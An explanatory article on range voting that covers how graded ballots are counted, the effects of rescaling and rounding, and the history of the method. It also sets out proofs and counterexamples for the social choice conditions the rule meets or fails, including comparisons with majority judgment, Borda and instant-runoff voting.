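# Range voting: choosing the candidate with the highest average grade

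## How range voting turns grades into a winner

Range voting is a method for electing a single winner. Each voter grades every candidate on the same scale, for instance from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest average grade wins. Grades carry more information than a vote for one candidate, or even a ranking, because a voter can show that two candidates are nearly level and a third is far behind. People often grade this way outside politics, as when customers rate services or teachers mark exams. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, points out that pollsters also ask people to grade politicians. An American survey uses a scale from 0 to 100, and the German Politbarometer uses one from −5 to +5.

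Range voting is one of dozens of rules in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. Theorists agree on how the count works but disagree about the rule's merits. Defenders like that it takes into account how strongly voters feel. Critics doubt that one voter's 7 means the same as another's, or expect voters to exaggerate once they see how their grades can affect the result.

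### Counting the grades

Suppose that *n* voters grade a list of candidates. The *grade set* contains the grades they may give. The *profile* is the full table of grades, with one row for each voter and one column for each candidate. If *g*₁(*x*) is the first voter's grade for candidate *x*, *g*₂(*x*) the second voter's, and so on, then the mean grade of *x* is

mean(*x*) = [*g*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ(*x*)] / *n*

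and the winner is the candidate with the largest mean.

When every voter has graded every candidate, the candidate with the highest total also has the highest mean, because every total is divided by the same number of voters, *n*. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, accordingly defines the rule by the sum. Adding also makes the count easy to organise. Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, notes that each polling place can add up its own ballots and send one subtotal per candidate to the centre, which some other rules do not allow.

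Here is an election with 100 voters and three candidates, graded from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 voters give | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 49 voters give | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 510 | 898 | 245 |
| Mean | 5.10 | 8.98 | 2.45 |

B wins easily, although A is the favourite of 51 voters and B of only 49. The 49 who favour B give A the lowest possible grade.

The organisers need to choose a tie-break before the count, because the definition above does not pick a winner when two candidates share the highest mean. SVVAMP, a software package for simulating elections, gives a tied election to whichever candidate comes first on the list.

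Some voters will leave a candidate ungraded. The counters can treat a blank as the lowest grade, in which case the candidate with the highest total still has the highest mean. Or they can leave blanks out and divide each candidate's total by the number of voters who graded that candidate. PlanetMath's *range voting* (2013) describes a common variant in which a voter may write "X" to express no opinion. If the counters leave out the X's, the highest total and the highest mean can belong to different candidates, and a candidate whom few voters graded may win. Macé avoids this problem by assuming that every voter grades every candidate.

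### Which grades a voter may give

The theory uses two kinds of grade set. The first is the interval [0,1], which lets a voter give any number from 0 to 1 and is convenient for proofs. Printed ballots need the second kind, a finite list of *K* grades ordered from worst to best, such as the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10.

The grades on a finite list can be words instead of numbers. Macé numbers such grades from worst to best, starting at 1, so Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The count then goes on as before. If the grades are already numbers but are unevenly spaced, renumbering them this way can change the winner. For example, 0, 1 and 5 become 1, 2 and 3, and adding those can produce a different winner from adding the original numbers. On evenly spaced lists, the two methods always agree.

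With *K* = 2, the rule becomes approval voting, which Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn introduced in 1978. Each voter gives each candidate 1 or 0, so a candidate's total is the number of voters who approve, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Several older rules also add up points, but range voting lets voters give any grade to any candidate and repeat grades as they like. Hillinger (2004), in *On the Possibility of Democracy and Rational Collective Choice*, calls this "voter sovereignty". Plurality voting uses the grades 0 and 1 but requires each voter to give a 1 to exactly one candidate. Without that requirement, it becomes approval voting. The Borda count has as many grades as candidates and requires each voter to use every grade once. Macé observes that without this requirement, it becomes range voting with as many grades as candidates.

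This freedom allows many different ballots. With five candidates, Hillinger counts 5 possible ballots under plurality voting, 30 under approval voting and 240 with three grades, leaving out ballots that give every candidate the same grade. By the same count, a scale from 0 to 10 allows 161,040.

The scale must still have a top and a bottom. Smith explains why by imagining an election among perfectly honest people. Each voter reports a *utility* for every candidate, a number for how much that candidate's victory would be worth to them, and the candidate with the largest sum wins. Honest voters need no limit on these numbers, but a single dishonest voter could decide the election by claiming an enormous utility for one candidate. A bounded scale prevents this. With *n* voters and grades in [0,1], one voter can shift a candidate's mean by at most 1/*n*. In the 100-voter election above, where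 the scale is ten times as long, the most one voter can shift it is a tenth of a point.

Utilitarianism is the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Range voting uses the same formula, a sum over persons. According to Macé, the practical difference is that utilities can be any numbers, while range voting restricts which numbers can be used as grades.

### Changing the scale

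Whether the ballot runs from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 1 makes no difference to the count. Multiply every grade by a positive number *b* and then add a constant *a*. A candidate whose mean was *m* now has the mean *a* + *bm*, so whoever was ahead stays ahead. Smith's own scale runs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 to each grade and halving the result turns it into [0,1]. In the example, the means 5.10, 8.98 and 2.45 become 0.02, 0.796 and −0.51 on Smith's scale, and B still wins. (Whether real voters would fill in a ballot with negative numbers the same way is a separate, empirical question.)

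The constant can even differ between voters. If one voter raises all their grades by one point, every candidate's total goes up by one and the order stays the same. But the multiplier must be the same for everyone, a condition that Hillinger takes from earlier work on utilitarian sums. If one voter gives A 3 and B 1, and another gives A 1 and B 2, A wins by 4 to 3. Multiplying only the second voter's grades by five turns them into 5 and 10, which still fit on a scale from 0 to 10. That voter still prefers B, but the preference now has five times the weight, and B wins by 11 to 8.

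Uneven relabelling keeps the grades in order but changes the gaps between them, which can change the winner. Suppose three voters grade two candidates, A and B, as Poor, Fair or Good. All three grade A as Fair, while one grades B as Good and the other two grade B as Poor. If the grades are worth 1, 2 and 3, A wins by 6 points to 5. If they are worth 1, 2 and 6, B wins by 8 points to 6 with the same grades from every voter.

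Macé calls a rule *additively separable* if it gives each grade a value, the same for all voters, and compares candidates by the sum of these values. Both ways of counting Poor, Fair and Good are additively separable. Range voting is the case where the values are evenly spaced. Even spacing looks natural for number grades because it is already printed on the ballot, but for words it is an assumption, since nothing in their meaning makes the step from Poor to Fair equal to the step from Fair to Good.

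How much this matters depends on the profile. In the 100-voter election, if the bottom grade stays at 0, the top grade becomes 1, and the grade 8 takes some value *v* in between, A's total is 51 and B's is 49 + 51*v*. B wins as long as *v* is greater than 2/51, or about 0.04, so A could win only if the relabelling put an 8 almost at the bottom of the scale.

### Rounding

A voter's opinion may be more precise than the ballot can record. SVVAMP therefore rounds each grade to the closest one allowed, and we can calculate how much damage this rounding can do.

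If a ballot has *K* evenly spaced grades on [0,1], neighbouring grades are 1/(*K* − 1) apart, so rounding to the nearest grade moves any single grade by at most half that distance. A candidate's mean moves by the average of these changes, so it also moves by at most half the distance. In the worst case, the leader's mean falls by that much and the rival's rises by that much, which narrows the gap by 1/(*K* − 1). Rounding therefore cannot reverse a lead larger than 1/(*K* − 1). On a ballot from 0 to 10, a lead of more than one point survives rounding to whole numbers.

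Smaller leads can be lost when grades are rounded to fit the ballot. Suppose two voters both give A a grade of 0.7, while one gives B 0.76 and the other gives B 0.6. A leads with an average of 0.70 to B's 0.68. If the ballot allows only 0, 1/2 and 1, and each voter picks the nearest grade, A gets 1/2 from both voters and B gets 1 and 1/2. B now wins with an average of 0.75 to A's 0.50.

Large leads can be lost too. Suppose 99 voters would give A 0.74 and B 0.26, and one voter would give A 0.74 and B 0.76. A leads by 0.475, with an average of 0.740 to B's 0.265. On the same three grades, all of A's marks become 1/2, as do 99 of B's, while B's last mark becomes 1. B then wins by 0.505 to 0.500. The guarantee for three grades starts at a lead of 0.5, and this example shows that the threshold could hardly be lower.

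Hillinger favours a scale of just three grades (for, against and neither), arguing that voters in a general election know too little for a five-point scale to add much information. If that is right, rounding opinions to three grades loses little. If voters do have finer opinions, rounding to three grades can in principle overturn a lead of nearly half the scale, while rounding to eleven can overturn a lead of at most a tenth. The worst case requires almost all the rounding errors to favour the same candidate, and in a large electorate with varied opinions many of them would cancel.

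B leads A by 0.388 of the scale in the 100-voter election, so any ballot with four or more evenly spaced grades is certain to keep B ahead. A ballot with two grades doesn't guarantee this, but B still wins because every 8 or 10 counts as an approval, giving B 100 approvals to A's 51.

### Other ways to count the same ballots

Anyone can derive a ranking, possibly with ties, from a voter's grades. Macé notes that the grades can't be recovered from the ranking, because it doesn't show how far apart they are. The same graded ballots can therefore be counted in quite different ways, two of which come up often in arguments about range voting.

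The first is pairwise majority comparison, which counts how many voters grade each of two candidates above the other and ignores by how much. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who wins this comparison against every rival. In the example, A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so A is the Condorcet winner. Range voting elects B because it also counts the size of the differences. The 51 voters who prefer A to B grade A two points higher, which gives A 102 points over B, while the other 49 grade B ten points higher, which gives B 490 points over A. The difference, 388 points, is B's lead over A in the table.

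Hillinger's 2005 paper states that if voters grade sincerely and keep to the given scale, the candidate with the highest total would also be the Condorcet winner. This is true if each two-candidate contest is decided by adding up the same grades. But the usual definition counts each voter once per contest, however far apart that voter's two grades are, and the example shows that the claim is false under that definition.

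The second count uses the median, which is the middle grade when a candidate's grades are sorted. With 100 voters, the median lies between the 50th and 51st grades, which are both 10 for A, both 8 for B and both 0 for C. *Majority judgment*, a rule devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, elects the candidate with the highest median and has a set procedure for ties. It would elect A here, because A's median is 10 even though 49 zeros lower A's mean to 5.10.

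### Sincere and strategic grades

So far the grades have been *sincere*, meaning that they report voters' opinions on the scale. A voter picks a *strategic* grade for its effect on who wins. For example, if the 51 voters who prefer A all lower B's grade from 8 to 0, B's mean drops to 4.90 and A wins with 5.10. Macé's theorems assume sincere ballots, and Macé discusses the incentives separately. This separation is sensible because a rule may handle the grades it receives very well and still give people reasons to misreport them.

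A voter can grade sincerely in more than one way. SVVAMP offers two methods for turning a simulated voter's utilities into grades. Rescaling stretches the utilities so that the voter's favorite candidate gets the top grade and the least favorite gets the bottom grade. Clipping changes only the utilities that lie outside the grading scale, moving them to the nearest end. Suppose a voter has utilities of 1, 0.8 and −0.6 for three candidates, and the ballot allows whole grades from 0 to 5. Rescaling and rounding give 5, 4 and 0, while clipping and rounding give 1, 1 and 0. Both ballots are sincere, but the first has far more influence on the result. The rescaled grades also depend on who is running, because a new candidate whom the voter liked less than all the others would change the bottom of the voter's scale.

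### Origins and names

Albert Heckscher, a Danish lawyer, proposed a rule of this kind in an 1892 University of Copenhagen dissertation on voting. Under his "immanent method", each voter gives every alternative a number between −1 and +1.

Smith's paper of December 2000 uses the same scale, and most of the modern literature on the interval version goes back to it. Smith describes the rule geometrically. With three candidates, a ballot is a point in a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. Approval voting allows only the corners of the cube, while range voting allows any point in it. The counters add the points together, and the candidate with the largest coordinate in the sum wins.

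In a 2004 paper, Hillinger allowed any finite, evenly spaced list of numbers as a voting scale and proposed the scale 1, 0, −1 under the name "evaluative voting". A year later, Hillinger called the whole family of methods "utilitarian voting" and credited Smith with introducing arbitrarily fine scales.

Macé then widened "evaluative voting" to cover every finite grade set and used "range voting" for the interval [0,1], both in the working paper and in the journal version, *Voting with evaluations* (2018). Outside the journals, the usual term is "score voting". The *Score voting* page on Electowiki, a wiki about electoral systems, uses that term for practical ballots, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, and keeps "range voting" for the mathematical model, though according to the page many people use the two interchangeably. It also lists "ratings summation" and "average rating" as other names for the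 same rule.

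## Conditions range voting satisfies, with proofs

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by *conditions*, general requirements that a rule either meets for every profile or breaks for some. Range voting meets ten of the standard ones. The proofs are short because they come from one line of algebra. If *T*(*x*) is the total of candidate *x*'s grades, then

*T*(*x*) − *T*(*y*) = [*g*₁(*x*) − *g*₁(*y*)] + … + [*g*ₙ(*x*) − *g*ₙ(*y*)]

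and *x* ranks above *y* exactly when this sum is positive. Each voter contributes the gap between their own two grades.

The proofs below make two assumptions. First, every voter grades every candidate, so ranking candidates by total is the same as ranking them by mean. (Some of the conditions fail if the counters leave blanks out of the mean.) Second, voters don't change their grades when a candidate enters or leaves or when two electorates merge.

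### Equal treatment of voters and candidates

*Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same when voters exchange ballots. An exchange changes only the order in which the grades are added, so every total stays the same. The proof works only if each ballot has the same weight. Macé gives weighted sums as rules that fail this condition, and a shareholders' meeting where grades count in proportion to shares would use such a rule. In the 100-voter election, if each of the 51 ballots that favour A counted five times, A would beat B by 2,550 to 2,530.

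*Neutrality* is the same requirement for candidates: if two candidates exchange all their grades, they must exchange places in the result. A rule that always elects the same candidate, whatever the ballots, is not neutral. Range voting meets the requirement when there are no ties, because it calculates every candidate's total with the same formula. A tie-break that favours the oldest candidate or the first on the list violates neutrality, so range voting is neutral only if the organisers report ties as ties or settle them by lot.

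### Responding to higher grades

*Strong Pareto* requires *x* to rank above *y* if every voter grades *x* at least as high as *y* and at least one voter grades *x* higher. In the sum above, no gap is then negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. This proof assumes complete ballots, since a blank would leave a gap undefined. *Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that fails this condition. It gives each candidate the midpoint between their best and worst grades, so a candidate with grades 0, 6 and 10 only ties with one who has 0, 5 and 10.

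*Monotonicity* requires that a candidate never fall in the ranking because a voter raises that candidate's grade and changes nothing else. Range voting satisfies this condition because the higher grade increases the candidate's total and does not change the other candidates' totals.

Instant-runoff voting fails this condition. Voters rank the candidates, and the counters repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate. Suppose 39 voters rank D > E > F, 35 rank E > F > D and 26 rank F > D > E. F is eliminated first, and D beats E by 65 to 35. If ten of the 35 instead move D from last place to first, E has only 25 first places and is eliminated first. F then beats D by 51 to 49, so ranking D higher on those ten ballots makes D lose.

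Using grades instead of rankings does not guarantee monotonicity. Aubin and colleagues treat each ballot as a point in space, with one coordinate per candidate, then find the point most central to the ballots and elect the candidate with the highest coordinate there. Under halfspace depth, one of many ways to define "central", this point has a large share of the voters on each side of every line through it. In an example with eight voters, one voter raises a candidate's grade from 0.3 to 0.4, and the candidate's coordinate at the central point falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

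### Other candidates on the ballot

*Independence of irrelevant candidates* requires the comparison of two candidates to depend only on the grades those two receive. Range voting satisfies this condition because the formula for *T*(*x*) − *T*(*y*) contains no other grades. For example, changing the 100 voters' grades for C leaves B ahead of A.

The Borda count fails on the same electorate. The 51 voters rank A > B > C and the 49 rank B > C > A, so with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, B beats A by 149 to 102. If the 49 voters moved C from second place to last, A would beat B by 151 to 149, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Relative utilitarianism also fails, because it rescales each ballot before adding, which makes the value of a grade depend on the voter's other grades.

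Some theorists doubt that a good rule should satisfy independence at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports Gerry Mackie's objection about the American presidential election of 2000. Under independence, a rule can't use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when it compares Al Gore with George W. Bush, yet Nader was on the ballot and, in the ordinary sense, quite relevant. The objection has some force against rules that use rankings, because a third candidate's position between two others is one of the few clues to how far apart a voter thinks they are. A graded ballot already records that distance, so range voting loses much less information by ignoring Nader.

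Independence is a statement about recorded ballots, and it compares two sets of opinions about the same candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who made the condition famous, illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the poll, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The encyclopedia points out that this example does not match the condition, because the opinions stay the same and one candidate disappears. Range voting passes both tests if the grades are fixed. If B dies after the count, the officials can strike out B's column, and A still beats C by 5.10 to 2.45.

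People might still have filled in their ballots differently if B had never run, since rescaled grades depend on who is running. Smith notes that even a newcomer whom everybody hates could change the result between two others if polls showed the newcomer as a likely winner and voters graded strategically. Smith adds that such a newcomer cannot affect an election among honest voters, but this is true only if those voters do not rescale their grades.

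A clone of candidate *x* is a new candidate whom every voter grades exactly as they grade *x*. *Independence of clones* requires that adding a clone neither help nor hurt anyone else. If voters don't change their existing grades, the clone gets the same total as *x* and the other totals stay the same, so the only possible change is that the clone shares a victory with *x*. If the clone's grades are only within some small ε of *x*'s on every ballot, its mean is within ε of *x*'s mean.

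Plurality voting fails independence of clones because clones split the vote. For example, suppose A beats B by 51 votes to 49. If a clone of A enters and takes 25 of A's votes, B wins with 49 votes to A's 26 and the clone's 25.

This proof requires the clones to have equal grades. Theorists who study rankings use a looser definition, under which two candidates are clones if no voter places anyone else between them. Suppose every voter grades *x* 1 and *x*′ 9, while half the voters give *y* 10 and the other half give *y* 0. Nobody places *y* between *x* and *x*′, so *x* and *x*′ are clones in the looser sense. Without *x*′, *y* beats *x* by an average grade of 5 to 1, but if *x*′ runs, *y* loses to *x*′ by 9 to 5. This hardly counts against range voting, since the voters regard *x* and *x*′ as very different.

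### Merging districts and adding voters

*Reinforcement* requires that if two separate electorates choose some of the same candidates, the combined electorate choose exactly those. Each candidate's combined total is the sum of their totals in the two electorates. If *x* wins in both, a rival with a lower total than *x* in either electorate also has a lower combined total, and a rival who ties with *x* in both still ties.

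The 100 voters form two districts of 50. The northern district has 40 voters who favour A and 10 who favour B, and the southern district has 11 who favour A and 39 who favour B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, total | 400 | 420 | 50 |
| South, total | 110 | 478 | 195 |
| Merged, total | 510 | 898 | 245 |

B wins by 20 points in the north and by 368 in the south, so B's lead after the districts merge is the sum, 388 points.

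Smith gives an instant-runoff election in which A wins both districts but loses when they are combined. In the first district, 70 voters rank A > B > C > D, 60 rank B > A > C > D, 53 rank C > B > A > D and 9 rank D > C > B > A. D is eliminated first, then B, and A beats C by 130 to 62. In the second district, 8 voters rank A > D > C > B and 5 rank D > B > A > C, so A has an immediate majority. When the districts are combined, D is still eliminated first, but the 5 ballots from the second district pass to B, which keeps B ahead of C by 65 to 62. C is eliminated next, all of C's ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 127 to 78.

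The proof requires complete ballots because it adds totals. It also requires fixed grades, and voters might grade differently in a larger contest. Smith raises this second reservation too. Voters who grade strategically may react to polls, and district polls may differ from national ones.

*Participation* requires that casting a sincere ballot never give a voter a worse result than staying at home. Suppose *x* wins without a certain voter and *y* wins when that voter takes part with grades *g*. Then *T*(*x*) ≥ *T*(*y*) before the new ballot, and *T*(*y*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *T*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) after it. Together these imply *g*(*y*) ≥ *g*(*x*), so the voter graded the new winner at least as high as the old one. The proof assumes that the new voter grades both candidates and that everyone else's grades stay the same.

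Suppose three voters give A grades of 5, 5 and 5, and give B grades of 3, 7 and 7. B leads by 17 points to 15. A fourth voter dislikes both but prefers B, and gives A 1 and B 2. B now leads by 19 to 16, so the fourth ballot has widened the lead of this voter's preferred candidate from 2 points to 3.

Majority judgment treats the same four ballots differently. Among the first three voters, B's median is 7 and A's is 5, so B wins. With the fourth voter, A's grades in order are 1, 5, 5, 5 and B's are 2, 3, 7, 7. When the number of grades is even, majority judgment takes the lower of the two middle grades, which is 5 for A and 3 for B, so A wins. The fourth voter, who prefers B, would have got a better result by not voting.

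Aubin and colleagues study a family of rules that summarise each candidate's grades in one number. For a given exponent *p*, the rule gives a candidate the number *m* that minimises the sum of |*g*ᵢ − *m*|*ᵖ* over all voters. This is the median when *p* = 1 and the mean when *p* = 2, while an infinite *p* gives the midpoint between the best and worst grades. They prove that for every *p* from 1 upwards except 2, the rule fails both reinforcement and participation.

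With *p* = 1.5, if one voter gives A 0.5 and B 1, and another gives A 0.5 and B 0.1, B leads by 0.55 to 0.50. A third voter who gives A 0 and B 0.1 changes the collective grades to 0.40 for A and 0.28 for B, so A wins even though the third voter prefers B. The mean (*p* = 2) avoids this because a new grade adds the same amount to a candidate's total regardless of the other grades. With any other exponent, the effect of a new grade depends on how far it lies from the rest.

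Aubin and colleagues do not consider these failures serious. They argue that the third voter's low grade for B shows that B has yet to win this voter's support, and that the voter only slightly prefers B to A. That may justify electing A in some cases, but it hardly helps the third voter, who definitely prefers B and would have got B by not voting.

### Reversed grades and small changes

*Reversal symmetry* requires the ranking to reverse when every grade *g* on [0,1] becomes 1 − *g*. With *n* voters, a total *T* then becomes *n* − *T*, which reverses the order of the totals. On a scale from 0 to 10, each grade becomes 10 − *g*, and the means in the 100-voter election become 4.90 for A, 1.02 for B and 7.55 for C. The order changes from B, A, C to C, A, B. Macé explains the idea behind a closely related condition by treating a grade of 0.7 as a vote of 0.7 for a candidate and 0.3 against,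 and it should make no difference which of these the counters add up. The proof needs a grade set that is symmetric about its midpoint. The grades 0, 1 and 5 don't meet this requirement, because reversing a grade of 1 gives 5 − 1 = 4, which is not on the ballot.

Adding the *squares* of the grades breaks the symmetry. If two voters give *x* grades of 1 and 0 and both give *y* 0.7, *x* leads by 1 to 0.98. Reversing the grades turns both of *y*'s into 0.3, and *x* still leads, by 1 to 0.18. Smith credits the mathematician Donald Saari with showing that the Borda count is the only symmetric rule among those that assign fixed points to each rank. This is right for three candidates, but with four, points of 6, 5, 1 and 0 also satisfy the condition as defined here, because reversing a ballot turns *p* points into 6 − *p*.

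*Continuity* requires that if *x* wins at every profile in a sequence, and the grades approach those of a final profile, then *x* also wins there, perhaps in a tie. Under range voting, *x*'s total is at least as large as every rival's throughout the sequence. Since each total is a continuous function of the grades, the same is true at the final profile.

The leximin rule, which compares candidates by their worst grades and looks at the second-worst only if the worst are equal, fails the condition. In an example from Macé, *x* has the grades *t* and 1/2, while *y* has 0 and 1. As long as *t* is positive, however small, *x* wins because its worst grade is higher. When *t* reaches 0, the worst grades are equal, and *y* wins because its other grade is 1 and *x*'s is 1/2. The condition matters only when grades come from an interval such as [0,1]. With a finite list of possible grades, a grade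 can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so every rule satisfies the condition.

### Why Arrow's theorem does not apply

Arrow published the best-known result in social choice theory in 1951. It concerns procedures that take in one *ordering* per voter, a ranking of all the candidates with ties allowed, and produce a social preference. With more than two candidates and a finite number of voters, no such procedure satisfies these five conditions together:

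- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of orderings.
- Social ordering: the result is always itself an ordering, so it never runs in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does society.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, society orders *x* and *y* the same way in both.

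Pairwise majority voting shows how the conditions conflict. If three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle violates the second condition, though majority voting meets the other four when there are at least three voters.

Range voting lies outside the theorem because its input is a table of grades, and the result can change while every voter's ordering stays the same. In Smith's example, two voters grade A, B and C. In the first profile, one voter's grades are 0, 1 and 2, and the other's are 0, 3 and 1, so B beats C 4 to 3. In the second, the grades are 0, 1, 3 and 0, 2, 1, so C beats B 4 to 3. The first voter ranks C > B > A in both profiles and the second ranks B > C > A in both, so no procedure that received only the orderings could give both results. If we applied Arrow's independence condition to the orderings behind the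 grades, range voting would fail it. Smith thinks this failure is desirable, since the candidate with more total utility differs between the two profiles.

We can still ask whether range voting meets Arrow's conditions once "ordering" becomes "list of grades" on the input side. It passes all five.

Range voting satisfies the domain condition because every possible table of grades has totals. Ranking the candidates by total always gives an ordering, because numbers can't form a cycle. If the three voters above give 2, 1 and 0 points to their first, second and third choices, each candidate gets 3 points, and the cycle becomes a three-way tie. Weak Pareto follows from strong Pareto.

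Nondictatorship holds whenever there are at least two voters. For any voter, suppose that voter gives *x* the top grade and *y* the bottom one, a second voter does the opposite, and everyone else grades the two equally. Then *x* and *y* have the same average, so society does not share the first voter's preference. Independence now requires that if each voter's grades for *x* and *y* are the same in two profiles, society orders *x* and *y* the same way in both. The earlier proof covers this version.

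Majority judgment passes the same five tests. Aubin and colleagues show that the mean and the median both satisfy a stronger form of independence, in which a candidate's collective grade depends only on that candidate's own grades. Escaping Arrow's theorem is therefore a weak argument for range voting over other grade-based rules. Reinforcement and participation distinguish range voting from majority judgment much better.

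Whether range voting escapes Arrow's theorem also depends on what the grades mean. Arrow deliberately left strength of preference out of the theorem because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Range voting adds grades on the assumption that voters share a scale. Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* that if people have different thresholds for the same grade, the combined grades often fail to reflect the group's opinion, and that under certain conditions Arrow's theorem applies again. The proofs above hold for the numbers on the ballots whether or not voters share a scale.

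### Verdicts and assumptions

| Condition | Verdict | Assumption used |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Satisfied | Every ballot has the same weight |
| Neutrality | Satisfied | Ties stand or go to a draw by lot |
| Strong Pareto | Satisfied | Complete ballots |
| Monotonicity | Satisfied | All other grades stay fixed |
| Independence of irrelevant candidates | Satisfied | Fixed grades, if a candidate enters or leaves |
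| Independence of clones | Satisfied for identically graded candidates | Fixed grades |
| Reinforcement | Satisfied | Complete ballots and fixed grades |
| Participation | Satisfied | Complete ballots, fixed grades for the other voters, a sincere newcomer |
| Reversal symmetry | Satisfied | Complete ballots and a grade set that is the same from both ends |
| Continuity | Satisfied | Grades from [0,1] and a fixed set of voters |
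| Arrow's five conditions, restated for grades | All satisfied | Complete ballots and at least two voters |

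## Conditions range voting fails, with counterexamples

Range voting fails several conditions that protect majorities, and the 100-voter election shows two of these failures. The *majority condition* requires a candidate to win if more than half the voters prefer that candidate to every other. A is the sole favourite of 51 voters, yet B wins. The *Condorcet winner condition* requires the Condorcet winner to win whenever there is one. A is the Condorcet winner, so B's victory breaks this condition too.

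A failure needs only two candidates. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, surveys 17 voting rules and gives this example on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1, 2 and 3 each give | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 4 gives | 3 | 10 |
| Voter 5 gives | 10 | 7 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Four of the five voters grade *x* above *y*, by a total of 6 points. Voter 4 grades *y* above *x* by 7 points, so *y* wins. According to Felsenthal, majority judgment is the only other rule in the survey that can overrule a majority in a two-candidate election.

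### Electing a majority's last choice

A *Condorcet loser* is a candidate who loses the head-to-head comparison with every rival. Many theorists think such a candidate should never win, but under range voting it can happen:

| | A | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 voters give | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 voters give | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 49 voters give | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 2.30 | 2.29 | 6.43 |

The same 51 voters rank L last, so L loses to A and to B by 51 to 49. L still wins under range voting by more than four points.

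L still wins if the 51 use the whole scale instead of only the grades from 3 to 5. Suppose 26 of them give A, B and L grades of 10, 5 and 0, and the other 25 give 5, 10 and 0. L's mean drops to 4.90, but A gets only 3.85 and B 3.80. The 51 voters all rank L last but disagree about who is best, so neither A nor B gets top grades from all of them. Plurality voting has a similar weakness. In another of Felsenthal's examples, three of seven voters put *a* first and the other four put *a* last but split their votes between *b* and *c*, so *a* wins.

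### How many grades a failure takes

Suppose a ballot has *K* evenly spaced grades and every voter grades one of two candidates above the other. Each voter's gap is then at least one step and at most *K* − 1 steps. If a share *q* of the voters prefer B by the largest possible gap and the rest prefer A by the smallest, B wins when

*q*(*K* − 1) > 1 − *q*, which is the same as *q* > 1/*K*.

On a scale from 0 to 10, *K* is 11, so a minority of just over 9% can prevail. For example, if 90 voters give A 10 and B 9, and ten voters give A 0 and B 10, B wins by 910 points to 900. On the interval [0,1], grades can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so a single voter can outweigh any number of voters who are close enough to indifferent.

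With three grades, a minority needs more than a third of the voters to defeat the majority's preferred candidate. If three voters give A 2 and B 1, and two voters give A 0 and B 2, B wins by 7 points to 6. With two grades, it would need more than half of the voters, so no minority could do this.

This is why approval voting is an exception. With grades 0 and 1, a voter's gap between *x* and *y* can only be 1, 0 or −1, so

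*T*(*x*) − *T*(*y*) = (voters who grade *x* above *y*) − (voters who grade *y* above *x*).

The difference between the totals equals the majority margin. If one candidate has the highest total without a tie, that candidate therefore beats every rival head to head and is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet loser always has the lowest total. If more than half the voters approve only *x*, then *x* wins every comparison and the election.

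All of this holds for majorities that appear on the ballots, but ballots with only two grades can fail to show a preference that a majority holds. If the 51 voters in the running example approve both A and B, their ballots don't show that they prefer A. Felsenthal judges approval voting by the voters' full rankings and therefore counts it among the rules that fail.

One of Felsenthal's examples has 15 voters: 6 rank *a* > *b* > *c*, 4 rank *b* > *c* > *a*, 4 rank *c* > *b* > *a* and 1 ranks *c* > *a* > *b*. If the last voter approves *c* and *a* while everyone else approves only their favourite, *a* wins with 7 approvals to 5 for *c* and 4 for *b*, although 8 of the 15 voters rank *a* last. The ballots don't show this majority because voters who approve only their favourite give their second and last choices the same grade. Adding more grades lets voters separate those choices, but it also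 lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority.

### Grades that hurt a favourite

*Later-no-harm* comes from the theory of ranked ballots. *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) describes it as the assurance that listing further preferences cannot harm any candidate already listed. The equivalent for grades is that raising the grade of a candidate you like less should never make a candidate you like more lose.

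Range voting fails this condition in the running example, because the 8s that A's supporters give B make A lose. A would still lose if only three of the 51 gave B an 8 and the other 48 gave B a 0, because B would have 514 points to A's 510.

A single voter can also change the winner by lowering one grade. In an example from Felsenthal, seven voters use a scale from 1 to 10, and *y* beats *x* by 30 points to 29. One voter gave *x* 10 and *y* 3. By giving *y* 1 instead, this voter would have reduced *y*'s total to 28 and made *x* the winner. Leaving *y* blank would have had the same effect if the counters treated blanks as the lowest grade. If they left blanks out of the mean, it would have increased *y*'s lead by raising *y*'s mean from 4.29 to 4.50.

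Range voting does satisfy the companion condition, *later-no-help*. Raising the grade of a less-liked candidate can't make a better-liked one win, because it increases only the less-liked candidate's total.

Instant-runoff voting satisfies later-no-harm because the counters look at a voter's second choice only after they have eliminated the first. In an example from Woodall, 30% of voters rank *a* > *b* > *c*, 25% rank *b* > *a* > *c*, 15% rank *c* > *a* > *b* and 30% rank *c* > *b* > *a*. The counters eliminate *b*, who has the fewest first places, and *a* then beats *c*. Yet *b* would have beaten either rival head to head by 55% to 45%. The 30% who rank *c* > *b* > *a* prefer *b* to the winner, but the counters never look at that preference because *c* stays in the race until the end.

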